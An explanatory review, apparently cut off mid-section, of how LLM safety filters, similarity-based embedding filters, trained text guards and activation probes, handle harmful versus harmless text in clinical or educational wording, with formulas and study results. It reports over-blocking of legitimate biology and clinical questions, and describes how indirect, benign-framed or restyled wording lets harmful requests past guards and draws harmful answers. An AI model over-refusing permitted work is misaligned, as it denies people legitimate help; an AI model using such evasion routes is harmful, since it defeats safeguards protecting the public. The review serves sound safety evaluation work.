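# Can text-classifier safety filters tell harmful content in clinical or educational wording from harmless technical writing?

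## What these filters do and what they are asked to separate

A safety filter is an automatic check that scores a text for harm and can block or flag it. Companies that offer large language models run filters on users' requests and the models' answers to keep the models from helping with weapons, cyberattacks, fraud or self-harm. Filtering is difficult because people also write about these subjects for ordinary reasons. Doctors ask about overdoses, students about pathogens and security engineers about malware, and their questions use many of the same words as the requests the filters are meant to stop.

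In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted wrongly blocking many questions because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August it narrowed the filter, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own tests. Many questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework now get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the filter. The general question is whether a filter can recognise harm in clinical or educational language without blocking the clinicians, students and scientists who use the same language.

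### The path of a request

Suppose a nursing student uploads lecture notes to Fable 5 and asks a question about them. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated checks run on every request and cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. The input filter can therefore block the request before the model responds, and the cause may be a paragraph in the notes rather than the question.

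If a request passes the filter, the model can still decline it, because developers separately train their models to refuse harmful requests. In its system card for GPT-5, OpenAI reports that training centred on refusal can make a model brittle when users obscure their intent. Such training also works poorly for dual-use subjects, where the same knowledge serves legitimate and harmful ends and a general answer may be safe while a detailed one is not. OpenAI therefore changed the training to focus on the safety of the answer rather than the user's intent.

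An output filter then checks what the model writes, sometimes while the model is still writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic filter that scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer batch by batch, together with the prompt. A later version puts a filter that uses little compute in front of one that uses more. The first scores all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the second, and only the second can refuse. On Fable 5, a block by the output filter cuts the answer off midway.

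By default, Fable 5 passes a blocked biology question to Opus 5, a less capable Anthropic model, so the user may still get an answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* states that Opus 5 has its own classifiers, which may also block the student's question.

Evidence about refusals is hard to interpret unless it records which component acted. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, distinguishes a system-level refusal, where the system returns an error or nothing at all, from a model-level refusal, where the model writes that it cannot help. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) counted what each component stopped. They tested 970 prompts, 720 labelled harmful and 250 harmless, on a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with Jev as the filter. Jev is a model that returns a probability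 for a judgment that the developer specifies. In one configuration, it blocked prompts with a harm score of 0.9 or more, let through those below 0.3, and checked the model's answer to anything in between. The input filter stopped 662 prompts, the model refused 15, and the output filter stopped 13 answers, six of which a coauthor later judged to be safe. The remaining 280 prompts, 40 of them labelled harmful, received answers.

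The filter provided nearly all the protection there because the model was weak and, without a filter, answered 527 of the 720 harmful prompts. A filter adds less protection to a better-trained model. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026), Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model from Google, answered only 60 of 647 harmful requests, even with eight attempts at each. Karne argues from this that a filter adds protection only on requests that the model would otherwise answer.

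### How the filters work

A similarity filter compares a text with stored examples. It converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts a model treats as alike lie close together. It flags the text when the embedding lies close enough to those of known harmful texts. Latent Guard, which Karne rebuilt for testing, is a filter of this family that takes its embedding h(x) of a prompt x from inside the protected model. Its score is

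score(x) = cos(h(x), m₁) − cos(h(x), m₀)

where m₁ is the average embedding of 100 harmful prompts, m₀ is the average for 100 harmless ones, and the cosine measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Nothing in the formula refers to harm as such. A prompt scores high because it resembles the harmful examples, in whatever respects the embedding happens to record.

A text guard is a language model that labels a request or an answer safe or unsafe. Developers make most guards by training a general language model on thousands of labelled texts until it reproduces the labels. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard were all trained this way, and they write out their verdicts as text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a much smaller guard that instead gives every label a probability in a single pass. It covers 14 categories of harm and counts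 a category as present when its probability is at least 0.5.

Other text guards read their rules at the moment of use. An operator gives a written policy to OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons from it to a verdict, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy. The test policy in Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* exempts sensitive topics that come up in education, news, fiction or prevention, provided the user does not seek to enable harm. A guard may still misapply such an exemption. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better, and that reasoning from a policy can take a lot of time and computation. Anthropic combined written rules with training for its August update by rewriting the rules behind its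 biology filter, developing new training data from them and retraining the filter.

An activation probe works without the text. A language model produces long lists of numbers, its activations, as it processes a request, and a probe is a small classifier that takes those numbers as input. In the simplest version that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe, the probe multiplies the activations xⱼ at each of the n tokens (words or pieces of words) by learned weights w, averages the results, and flags the request if

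σ( (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ + b ) > τ

Here b is a learned constant, σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is the threshold. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, the best probes did about as well as a full language model used as a filter, with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. Google now runs probes in Gemini.

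### Register, explicitness, content and purpose

Register is the style of language typical of a setting, such as a clinic, a classroom or a laboratory. Karne defines explicitness as how directly a request states its aim, whatever that aim is. Content is the information or help that a full answer would supply. Purpose is what the person intends to do with the answer.

Content, register and explicitness can each change while the others stay fixed. "How does aspirin bring down a fever?" and "What is the antipyretic mechanism of acetylsalicylic acid?" have the same content in different registers. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of stealing a car in the video game GTA 4, which can illustrate a change in explicitness. A player can ask outright how to do it, or can mention being stranded on foot beside a row of parked cars and ask what to try next. The player wants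 the same help and uses the same everyday tone in both cases, but the second question is less direct.

Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a running program. Replacing "a Python process" with "a person" changes the content of the question but keeps its verb, grammar and directness. The same text can also serve different purposes. One administrator may ask how to kill a Python process because it has frozen, and another because they want to ruin a colleague's overnight calculation.

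Röttger and colleagues built XSTest around changes of content. It has 250 safe prompts that use alarming words and 200 unsafe counterparts made with minimal edits. *aiXamine* (2025), a later evaluation suite that reuses the test, lists further pairs, such as killing a mosquito in one's room and killing a disliked person. Meta's Llama 2 model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts, including 24 of the 25 that placed violent words in a safe context such as a sport or a video game. Those 2023 results measured the model's own refusals, without a separate filter, but the test is still used for filters. Every prompt is a single short question, mostly in everyday English, so XSTest can expose a filter that reacts to alarming words but gives little evidence about clinical or laboratory language.

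Crossing wording with content gives four combinations:

| | Harmless content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| **Plain wording** | How to kill a Python process | How to kill a person |
| **Technical wording** | A pharmacist's question about painkiller doses for a patient with liver disease | A request for help with a toxic weapon, written up as routine laboratory work |

A filter can block a pharmacist's legitimate question if it treats technical language as a sign of danger, or allow a request for help with a weapon if it treats that language as a sign of respectability. Anthropic's launch filter for Fable 5 erred toward blocking legitimate questions because, the company writes, sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

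Formal wording does not always help harmful text get past a filter. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 guards on safe and unsafe texts from eight domains and found that IBM's two Granite Guardian models did well on formal language. The smaller one caught 84% of the unsafe texts about education. A guard based on GPT-4o caught 52% of those texts but 83% of the unsafe texts from online communities. Kang and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from what each guard's training emphasised. However, subject matter and style change together in these data, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of style.

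The question therefore has three parts: whether a filter can recognise harmful content in technical wording, whether it can pass harmless text in the same wording, and whether it can infer a purpose that the text does not state. Success on one does not ensure success on another, since a filter that recognises disguised harm may still block half of a hospital's questions. Inferring purpose is the hardest, because some legitimate science has the same content as its misuse. Anthropic points out, for example, that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine prevents. If two people send identical words for different purposes, a filter that receives only those words has no basis for treating them differently.

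### Counting both errors

Most filters give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold the operator chooses. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags. The counts below come from Cognetti and Krishnamachari's test of Jev as an input filter. AdvBench is a collection of openly harmful requests.

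| Threshold | AdvBench, harmful: flagged of 520 | XSTest, unsafe: flagged of 200 | XSTest, safe: flagged of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 517 (recall 99.4%) | 181 (recall 90.5%) | 24 (false positive rate 9.6%) |
| 0.90 | 510 (recall 98.1%) | 151 (recall 75.5%) | 1 (false positive rate 0.4%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.90 let through 23 more harmless prompts and 37 more harmful ones. Thirty of the harmful ones came from XSTest, whose unsafe prompts closely resemble safe ones. A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harmful texts it was measured on.

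AUROC is the probability that a filter scores a random harmful text above a random harmless one. Suppose two harmful texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless texts score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful text scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so it is convenient for comparing filters but a poor guide to what a filter will block. Karne set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary requests, a strict limit that makes sense when nearly all traffic is harmless. At that threshold, WildGuard flagged only 54% of indirectly worded harmful requests, despite an AUROC of 0.96 on them. The rest fell below the threshold even though they scored above most harmless texts.

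A filter's recall and false positive rate have to be reported together, because a filter that blocks everything has 100% recall and one that blocks nothing has no false positives. Both figures must also come from the same threshold. Jev's 99.4% recall on AdvBench and its 0.4% false positive rate come from different thresholds, so no single setting of the filter achieves both. Overall accuracy is not enough to compare filters either, since *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a model reason before its verdict can raise accuracy but lower recall where the false positive rate has to be low.

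Looking at both rates also shows whether a change has improved a system's judgement or only made it stricter. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separate the two with formulas from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses, F is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the model separates safe from unsafe requests better, and a lower c means it is more likely to refuse requests of either kind. Across 13 models, c averaged 0.302 with system prompts that stressed refusing and 0.553 with prompts that stressed answering, and it was lower with the refusing prompts in every model. The effects on d′ were smaller and inconsistent. The experiment measured the models'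 own refusals, and three of the models were tested on only about 30 requests each, but the same calculation applies to a filter. If an updated filter catches more harmful clinical text, it may be better at recognizing harm, or it may just flag more clinical text.

The right threshold depends on how serious each type of error is. Artificial Analysis says clinical and diagnostic tools should favour recall and accept more false positives. That advice fits poorly with the uses discussed here, because the harmless text in a clinical tool is itself clinical writing. Doctors and patients would bear nearly all of those false positives, and a false-positive rate measured on everyday questions would not show how many there are.

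## How similarity filters compare a request with known harmful ones

A similarity filter needs a collection of harmful texts, an encoder (the model that turns a text into an embedding) and a threshold. The design is appealing largely because an operator who discovers a new kind of misuse can add an example to the collection without retraining anything. Its weak point is the encoder, which developers usually train for other purposes, such as matching paraphrases or pairing questions with answers.

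### From text to verdict

The encoder reads a text x and returns a list of d numbers, v = (v₁, …, v_d). Small encoders return a few hundred numbers and larger ones a thousand or more. The filter then normalises the list by dividing it by its length:

f(x) = v / ‖v‖,  where ‖v‖ = √(v₁² + … + v_d²)

After this step every embedding has length 1 and differs from the others only in direction. The cosine similarity between the request x and a stored example c is the sum of the products of their coordinates:

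cos(x, c) = f(x) · f(c) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) fᵢ(c)

It equals 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A filter with N stored examples gets N similarities and has to turn them into one score. It can take the highest,

s(x) = maxⱼ f(x) · f(cⱼ)

or it can compare the request with the average of the examples, often called the centroid:

s(x) = f(x) · m / ‖m‖,  where m = (1/N) Σⱼ f(cⱼ)

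In both cases the filter flags the request if s(x) ≥ τ.

Under the highest-similarity rule, one close match is enough to flag a request. Adding an example to the collection can raise a text's score but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold the filter flags at least as many texts as before, and some of the extra texts may be harmless. Under the average rule, a request must resemble the collection as a whole to be flagged, so a single unusual example has little effect.

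### An example with three axes

The coordinates of a real embedding have no labels, but this example uses a hypothetical encoder with three labeled coordinates: topic, wording (positive for blunt, negative for clinical) and harm (positive for harmful, negative for harmless). Four texts deal with the same drug, and the filter has stored the first.

| Text | Topic, wording, harm | Similarity to the blunt harmful request | Similarity to the harmful clinical text |
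|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt harmful request | (3, 2, 1) | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| Harmful clinical text | (3, −2, 1) | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Harmless clinical text | (3, −2, −1) | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Harmless blunt text | (3, 2, −1) | 0.86 | 0.29 |

Each list has length √14, so the similarity of any two is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by 14. The stored request has a similarity of (9 − 4 + 1)/14 = 0.43 to the harmful clinical text and (9 + 4 − 1)/14 = 0.86 to the harmless blunt text.

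A threshold of 0.4 flags both the harmful clinical text and the harmless blunt one, while a threshold of 0.9 flags neither. No threshold flags only the harmful text, because the harmless one scores higher. The operator could also store the harmful clinical text, but the harmless clinical text has a similarity of 0.86 to it. The filter would then have the same problem with clinicians that it had with people who write bluntly.

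These results follow from the sizes chosen for the axes. Wording contributes 2 and harm only 1, so changing a text's wording moves it further than changing it from harmful to harmless. If the two sizes were swapped, the harmful clinical text would have a similarity of 0.86 to the stored request and the harmless blunt one 0.43, and the filter would work. Whether similarity filters can handle clinical language depends largely on how far harm and wording move a text in real embeddings.

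Averaging can help even with the original numbers. The average of the two harmful texts is (3, 0, 1), because their differences in wording cancel out. Both harmful texts have a similarity of 0.85 to this average and both harmless ones 0.68, so a threshold of 0.75 separates them. But the wording cancels out only if the collection covers both wordings evenly. All four texts here also share one topic, and an average over poisons, malware and fraud together would not lie close to any of them.

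### How a trained classifier differs

A linear classifier on embeddings learns from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless texts. It computes a weighted sum, as the simple activation probe does, but from the embedding instead of the model's activations:

p(x) = σ( w · f(x) + b ),  and it flags x if p(x) ≥ τ

A similarity filter with a single stored request also computes a weighted sum, but its weights are the coordinates of that request. In the example above, it gives wording twice the weight of harm. A trained classifier can learn weights of 0 for topic, 0 for wording and 1 for harm, which sort all four texts correctly.

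Whether the classifier learns those weights depends on its training data. If every harmful training text is blunt and every harmless one is clinical, the difference between the two averages is (3, 2, 1) − (3, −2, −1) = (0, 4, 2). A classifier that uses this difference as its weights, with b = 0, separates the training texts perfectly. But it gives the harmful clinical text a negative sum and the harmless blunt text a positive one, so it misclassifies both.

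Examples from only one class are even less useful. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) used four encoders to score models' answers by their similarity to an average safe answer. The scores ranked safe and unsafe answers weakly or even in reverse order, and did worse than simple style features. Adding an explicit reference class improved the ranking. Latent Guard makes this kind of comparison when it subtracts the similarity to a harmless average.

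### How far harm moves a real embedding

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured how well encoders separate harmful texts from harmless ones that closely resemble them. They paired each safe prompt in XSTest with an unsafe counterpart, writing the 50 that were missing, and computed the similarity within each pair using 11 encoders. A high similarity means the encoder captures little of the difference that a filter must detect.

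Raw cosines could not be compared across encoders. Two randomly chosen prompts had an average cosine of 0.09 in one encoder and 0.72 in another. Kim and colleagues therefore rescaled each value by the encoder's average for random pairs:

normalised similarity = (cos − mean) / (1 − mean)

After rescaling, a random pair of texts scores about 0 and an identical pair scores 1. A raw cosine of 0.86 becomes 0.85 in the first encoder and 0.50 in the second, so an operator who changes the encoder has to set the threshold again.

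| Kind of pair | What separates the safe prompt from the unsafe one | Mean normalised similarity |
|---|---|---|
| History | A question about facts, or one that presumes a biased opinion | 0.64 |
| Context | A safe setting such as a video game, or real life | 0.59 |
| Definitions | Asking what a harmful word means, or misusing it | 0.52 |
| Targets | A harmless target, or a person | 0.49 |
| Homonyms | The harmless or the harmful sense of a word | 0.42 |
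| Figurative language | A figure of speech, or its literal counterpart | 0.36 |

Encoders did best when the harmful and harmless versions were about different subjects. For example, killing a Python process and killing a person are different topics, so their embeddings are farther apart. Encoders did worst when only the stance or setting changed. Clinical and educational requests are probably most like the context pairs, since a hospital or classroom setting can also make a question about a dangerous subject acceptable.

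These averages don't translate directly into error rates, because a filter could tolerate a similarity of 0.59 between safe and unsafe prompts if the unsafe ones were much closer to each other. Kim and colleagues took 939 unsafe prompts in 12 categories of harm, found the ten others most similar to each prompt, and counted how many belonged to the same category. Requests for private data and prompts based on stereotypes clustered well, while disinformation and hate speech were scattered. One stored example of disinformation therefore helps a filter recognize few other forms of it.

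Larger encoders were somewhat better at separating unsafe prompts from similar safe ones. The researchers had GPT-4 turn each of the 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones and recorded how similar the closest one was to the original. Across four sizes of the Sentence-T5 encoder, this similarity fell from 0.68 in the smallest to 0.60 in the largest. The lowest value, 0.57, came from LLM2vec-Mistral, an encoder made from a large language model. However, some of GPT-4's safe versions changed most of the sentence, so part of the separation may reflect different wording.

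Encoders have not improved uniformly. LLM2vec-Mistral reduced the similarity of the context pairs to 0.43, but its 0.65 on history pairs was slightly worse than the average of all 11 encoders. LLM2vec-Llama3 led a general embedding benchmark among models trained on public data, yet it separated safe from unsafe prompts less well than LLM2vec-Mistral. An encoder that scores better on general tasks therefore won't necessarily make a better safety filter. The study dates from 2024 and used short, simple English prompts, so it doesn't show how the newest encoders treat a page of clinical prose.

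### How far wording moves it

*Safe-Embed* changed the harm and kept the wording nearly constant. A study of dialects did the reverse. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, had a language model rewrite 4,616 prompts for image generators in five English dialects, then translated them back to check that the content had survived. One of the filters they tested, LatentGuard, compares a prompt's embedding with stored harmful concepts. (It is a different system from Latent Guard, despite the name.)

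LatentGuard flagged 37.3% of the toxic prompts and 3.8% of the harmless ones when they were written in standard American English. With the same prompts in African American Vernacular English, the shares rose to 52.4% and 8.1%. In Indian English, they fell to 34.6% and 1.3%. Changing only the style of the prompts therefore changed both recall and the false positive rate.

Unfamiliar spelling might explain such shifts, so the researchers added random typing errors to the standard prompts until the embeddings had moved as far as the dialect had moved them. When matched to African American Vernacular English, the errors lowered recall on toxic prompts by 3.6 percentage points, whereas the dialect had raised it by 15.1. On harmless prompts, the errors raised the false positive rate by 3.1 points and the dialect raised it by 4.3, so most of the dialect's extra false positives may come from unfamiliar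 text in general.

Content still affected these embeddings more than dialect did. In CLIP, a general-purpose encoder, a toxic prompt and its version in African American Vernacular English had an average similarity of 0.81, compared with 0.41 for two different prompts about the same kind of harm. But a filter uses a similarity threshold, so even a small change in similarity can change whether it flags a text. No native speakers checked the dialect versions. The audit shows that style can change an embedding filter's result, but it doesn't show how clinical style affects it, because a dialect is not a professional register.

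Attackers can also deliberately change a prompt's style to evade detection. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026) tested five harmful-prompt detectors against a program that rewrites a text's style while preserving its meaning. When the program was set to rewrite 40% of each prompt, three of the five failed to detect harmful prompts on one dataset. The program used each detector's classifications to guide its rewriting, so the result applies to a persistent attacker and is weak evidence about how detectors treat a doctor who writes in technical language.

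### Thousands of stored prompts at a strict threshold

Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*, tested the highest-similarity rule on a larger scale. Their codebook, the collection of stored examples, held 13,811 English prompts written to make a model ignore its instructions or its safety training. This was what remained of 15,237 prompts after they removed duplicates, fragments and prompts that neither of two text guards confirmed as unsafe. They then chose thresholds to keep false positives at or below 1%. For English prompts, the table gives AUROC for the BGE-M3 encoder and recall for all three encoders.

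| Test set | AUROC, BGE-M3 | Recall, BGE-M3 | Recall, multilingual-e5-large | Recall, jina-embeddings-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the codebook's own source | 0.83 | 25.6% | 24.4% | 12.4% |
| Prompt injections from another source | 0.99 | 91.9% | 95.2% | 93.8% |
| JailbreakBench, varied harmful requests | 0.62 | 23.0% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Aegis 2.0, unsafe content of many kinds | 0.62 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% |

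Prompt injections are instructions meant to override the developer's, and many follow stock templates. The filter recognised these templates well in the second test set. On Aegis 2.0, an Nvidia collection and the hardest of the test sets, it missed about 97% of the unsafe prompts with both the best and the worst of the three encoders. Changing the encoder made a large difference on some of the other test sets.

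The poor result on Aegis cannot be attributed to wording alone, because a codebook of injection prompts contains few examples of the other subjects in Aegis. A request about a subject with no similar stored example will score low however it is worded. Harmful clinical text would often differ from the stored examples in both wording and subject, since a collection of known attacks is unlikely to contain much of it.

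Results are more favourable for translation, which replaces nearly every word but keeps the content. When Alanova and colleagues translated the second test set into Russian, Chinese and Arabic but kept the codebook entirely in English, recall with BGE-M3 fell from 91.9% to between 78.5% and 87.7%. An encoder can therefore learn to ignore large differences in wording. However, BGE-M3 is designed to give similar representations to the same content in different languages, and it may not also give them to a blunt request and its clinical equivalent.

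Storing more examples caught slightly more unsafe prompts but flagged many more safe ones. In a separate test on the first set, at a much looser threshold, a quarter of the codebook flagged 94.8% of the unsafe English prompts and 63.2% of the safe ones. The full codebook flagged 98.1% and 80.1%, raising recall by 3 percentage points and false positives by 17. The filter scores each prompt by its highest similarity to any stored example, so adding examples can raise a prompt's score but never lower it. The study also reports a 96% cut in successful attacks on this set. That is hard to reconcile with a recall of about a quarter at the strict threshold, and it fits better with a loose setting that would block most safe prompts too.

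### Trained classifiers in practice

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) trained seven kinds of classifier on embeddings from a small encoder. The best one, built from decision trees, caught 95.9% of harmful prompts at a threshold of 0.25. Logistic regression, the linear classifier described above, caught 94.7% and flagged 5.4% of the harmless prompts. The whole check took a few hundredths of a second, compared with the quarter of a second the paper cites for a text guard.

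The harmful and harmless prompts behind these results differ in more than harm. The harmful training prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a collection of attempts to provoke a model into bad behaviour, and the harmless ones came from AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. A classifier can do well on such data by learning the style of each source, as the classifier in the three-axis example did with blunt wording. Ahmed and colleagues tested on harmful prompts from new sources, which guards against part of this problem, but their harmless test prompts again came from AlpacaEval. They write that AlpacaEval includes medical and legal questions but give no false positive rate for them.

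At a threshold of 0.25, the classifier caught none of 60 harmful requests that had a benign framing such as research or education. With the threshold lowered to 0.03, it caught all 60 and flagged none of 2,000 harmless prompts, according to the study. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the framing weakens the harmful signal and moves the embedding to a region between the harmful and harmless clusters, as the wording axis does in the example.

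As a remedy, they propose switching to the lower threshold whenever a request shows signs of research or educational framing. They acknowledge that honest students and researchers also frame their questions this way. These users would face a threshold about eight times lower than everyone else's. The claim of no false positives is based on general instructions, so it can't show how many of these users' questions the filter would block.

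The preprint's figures also conflict. Most scores for the framed requests fall between 0.019 and 0.023, below the 0.03 threshold that supposedly catches them all. The highest score reported for any harmless prompt is 0.027, so a threshold of 0.25 should produce no false positives, but the precision reported for the same classifier implies that it flagged about one harmless prompt in 20. The document still has template text in place of author biographies. Its account of how framing shifts an embedding is plausible, but its exact rates need confirmation.

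Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, compared two filters for keeping unrelated questions away from a Japanese chatbot that answers queries about export controls. One filter averaged the embeddings of 86 permitted questions and refused any request too far from that average. The other was a linear classifier trained on the same 86 questions and 86 unwanted ones. To test both, they added between one and five random export-control terms to each of 336 unwanted questions. The table shows how many of these questions each filter still refused.

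| Encoder | Average, one term added | Average, five terms | Classifier, one term | Classifier, five terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 98.5% | 100% | 98.2% | 51.5% |
| bge-m3 | 71.4% | 28.6% | 97.0% | 70.2% |
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55.1% | 8.9% | 98.2% | 68.5% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71.4% | 58.3% | 96.4% | 64.3% |
| sentence-bert-base | 78.0% | 19.6% | 89.3% | 56.6% |

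Rzepka and colleagues conclude that the average is more robust than the classifier, but this holds only for the strongest encoder. With each of the other four encoders, the classifier refused more of the unwanted questions, whether they contained one added term or five. In nearly every row, a few specialist words were enough to make an unrelated question look like part of the field.

The experiment measures relevance, not harm. The average represents permitted questions, so a harmful question about export controls would lie close to it and pass. The published rates also do not show how many legitimate questions the filters refused, so the 100% in the first row could reflect accurate filtering or a threshold so strict that it also rejects unusual but legitimate questions.

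### Matching a summary instead of the text

If the encoder gives too much weight to wording, a filter can remove the original wording before comparing texts. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a version of this in *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*. A language model lists the strategies used in each known attack and combines them into a short description, which the researchers call the attack's essence. The filter stores the embeddings of these descriptions. The language model then describes each new request in the same way, and the filter looks for stored descriptions with a cosine similarity above 0.5. If it finds any, it gives the language model the request, the five closest descriptions and the attacks they came from, and the model makes the final decision.

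The researchers tested the method on attacks whose surface form they had altered in eight ways. Only 5.7% of these attacks drew a harmful answer, and the filter blocked 2.2% of harmless requests. An existing embedding-based defence let through 44.7% of the attacks and blocked 12.3% of the harmless requests. The harmless set is relevant here because it combined XSTest's safe prompts with ordinary requests altered in the same ways as the attacks.

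However, the essence describes the disguise, such as the adoption of a role or an appeal to fiction, rather than what the person wants. A quality check rejects any description that mentions the harmful act itself. Of the three axes in the example, the essence keeps wording and discards topic and harm. A harmless request in a familiar disguise will therefore match a stored attack, and the final decision has to distinguish the two.

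Xiang and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn to see what each contributed.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 5.7% | 2.2% |
| Raw texts in place of descriptions | 21.6% | 22.1% |
| Similarity alone, without the final decision | 35.4% | 36.3% |
| Full system with a 14-billion-parameter model | 24.7% | 12.7% |
| Full system with an 8-billion-parameter model | 25.9% | 17.2% |

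The descriptions clearly help, but similarity between them is a poor basis for blocking. Without the final decision, the filter stopped more than a third of harmless requests and missed about as many attacks. The results also depend on having a capable language model and on how many descriptions the filter retrieves. The full system used Qwen-Plus and did much worse with the two smaller models. Retrieving three, seven or ten descriptions instead of five raised the share of harmless requests blocked from 2.2% to between 7.6% and 10.2%.

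Intention Analysis, a defence in which the model states the user's intention before it answers, blocked 34.9% of the harmless requests in the same tests, so asking for the intention is not an easy substitute. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the disguises misled the model about what the users wanted. Their own system gives the model similar attacks from a collection to compare with the request, but it cannot recognise a strategy missing from that collection. The similarity search mainly selects these examples, and a language model reads the full request and decides whether to block it.

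## How wording changes the verdict of a trained text guard

A trained text guard decides whether a text is harmful without consulting a collection of stored attacks. Training on labelled texts could in principle teach it to ignore wording altogether. In a September 2026 preprint, Karne tested how far current guards do this by varying how directly harmful requests state their aim while keeping the requests otherwise the same. Explicitness had a large effect on the guards' verdicts. This is only indirect evidence about clinical and educational wording, which can be just as explicit as everyday speech.

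### One request at three levels

The 647 requests came from three public collections, Aegis 2.0 (193), HarmBench (168) and StrongREJECT (286). Each request has three versions. The indirect version implies the aim, the direct version states it plainly in neutral language, and the blunt version states it without softening. Karne used the original text as whichever version it matched and had a language model, Claude Opus 5, write the other two. Only 14 originals were indirect, so nearly all the indirect versions are machine-written.

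Two language models then scored every version for explicitness on a scale from 1 to 10 and confirmed that it asked for the same thing in the same detail. The average scores were 3.3 for indirect wording, 6.2 for direct and 9.1 for blunt. Two people also examined 100 sets of three versions each. They judged that the versions made the same request in 97% and 100% of the sets, one figure for each person, and picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83%. They had more trouble telling direct from blunt, and reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33% of the sets, where guessing would give 17%. The difference between indirect wording and the other two levels is therefore much better established than the one between direct and blunt.

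Gemma-4-31B-IT, the protected model, got eight attempts at each version. It answered 12 of the 647 requests at least once when they were blunt, 71 when they were direct and 340 when they were indirect. It refused 344 requests on every attempt in blunt form but answered them in a softer one.

The soft wording usually got the user the same help as the original request would have sought, so most of the softer requests were not simply milder ones that the model was right to answer. Karne had two automated graders compare the answers with the original request, and for 297 of the 344 requests, both found at least one answer harmful. Two people judged a sample of 200 answers and called nearly all of them harmful.

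It is less clear that a careful reader would recognise every indirect request as harmful. The people and models that checked the rewrites could compare the versions, but a guard receives only one. Some of the guards' misses may therefore be requests whose aim is unclear from the text alone.

The set also has a gap in biology. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to handle. Most of those 29 were about biology, so the results give little evidence about the subject on which Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 was strictest.

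### What the guards flagged

Karne set the 1% thresholds using ordinary prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept each threshold fixed for all three levels. The last column shows how many of the 344 requests had a wording that the guard let through and the model answered.

| Text guard | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | AUROC, indirect | Let through, of 344 |
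|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 0.70 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 0.85 | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 0.96 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% | 0.86 | 153 |

All four guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. The guard that reasons from a written policy, gpt-oss-safeguard, changed least with wording, but it also missed about a quarter of the blunt requests. Its figures are the least stable in the study, with between 17% and 25% of requests changing verdict from one run to the next. Its scores cluster so close to 1 that numerical noise decides some verdicts. The table gives the majority verdict of three runs.

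For the other three guards, most of the loss came between direct and indirect wording. Qwen3Guard lost 10 percentage points between blunt and direct wording, but 49 between direct and indirect. A neutral tone alone had a fairly small effect as long as the request's aim was still explicit.

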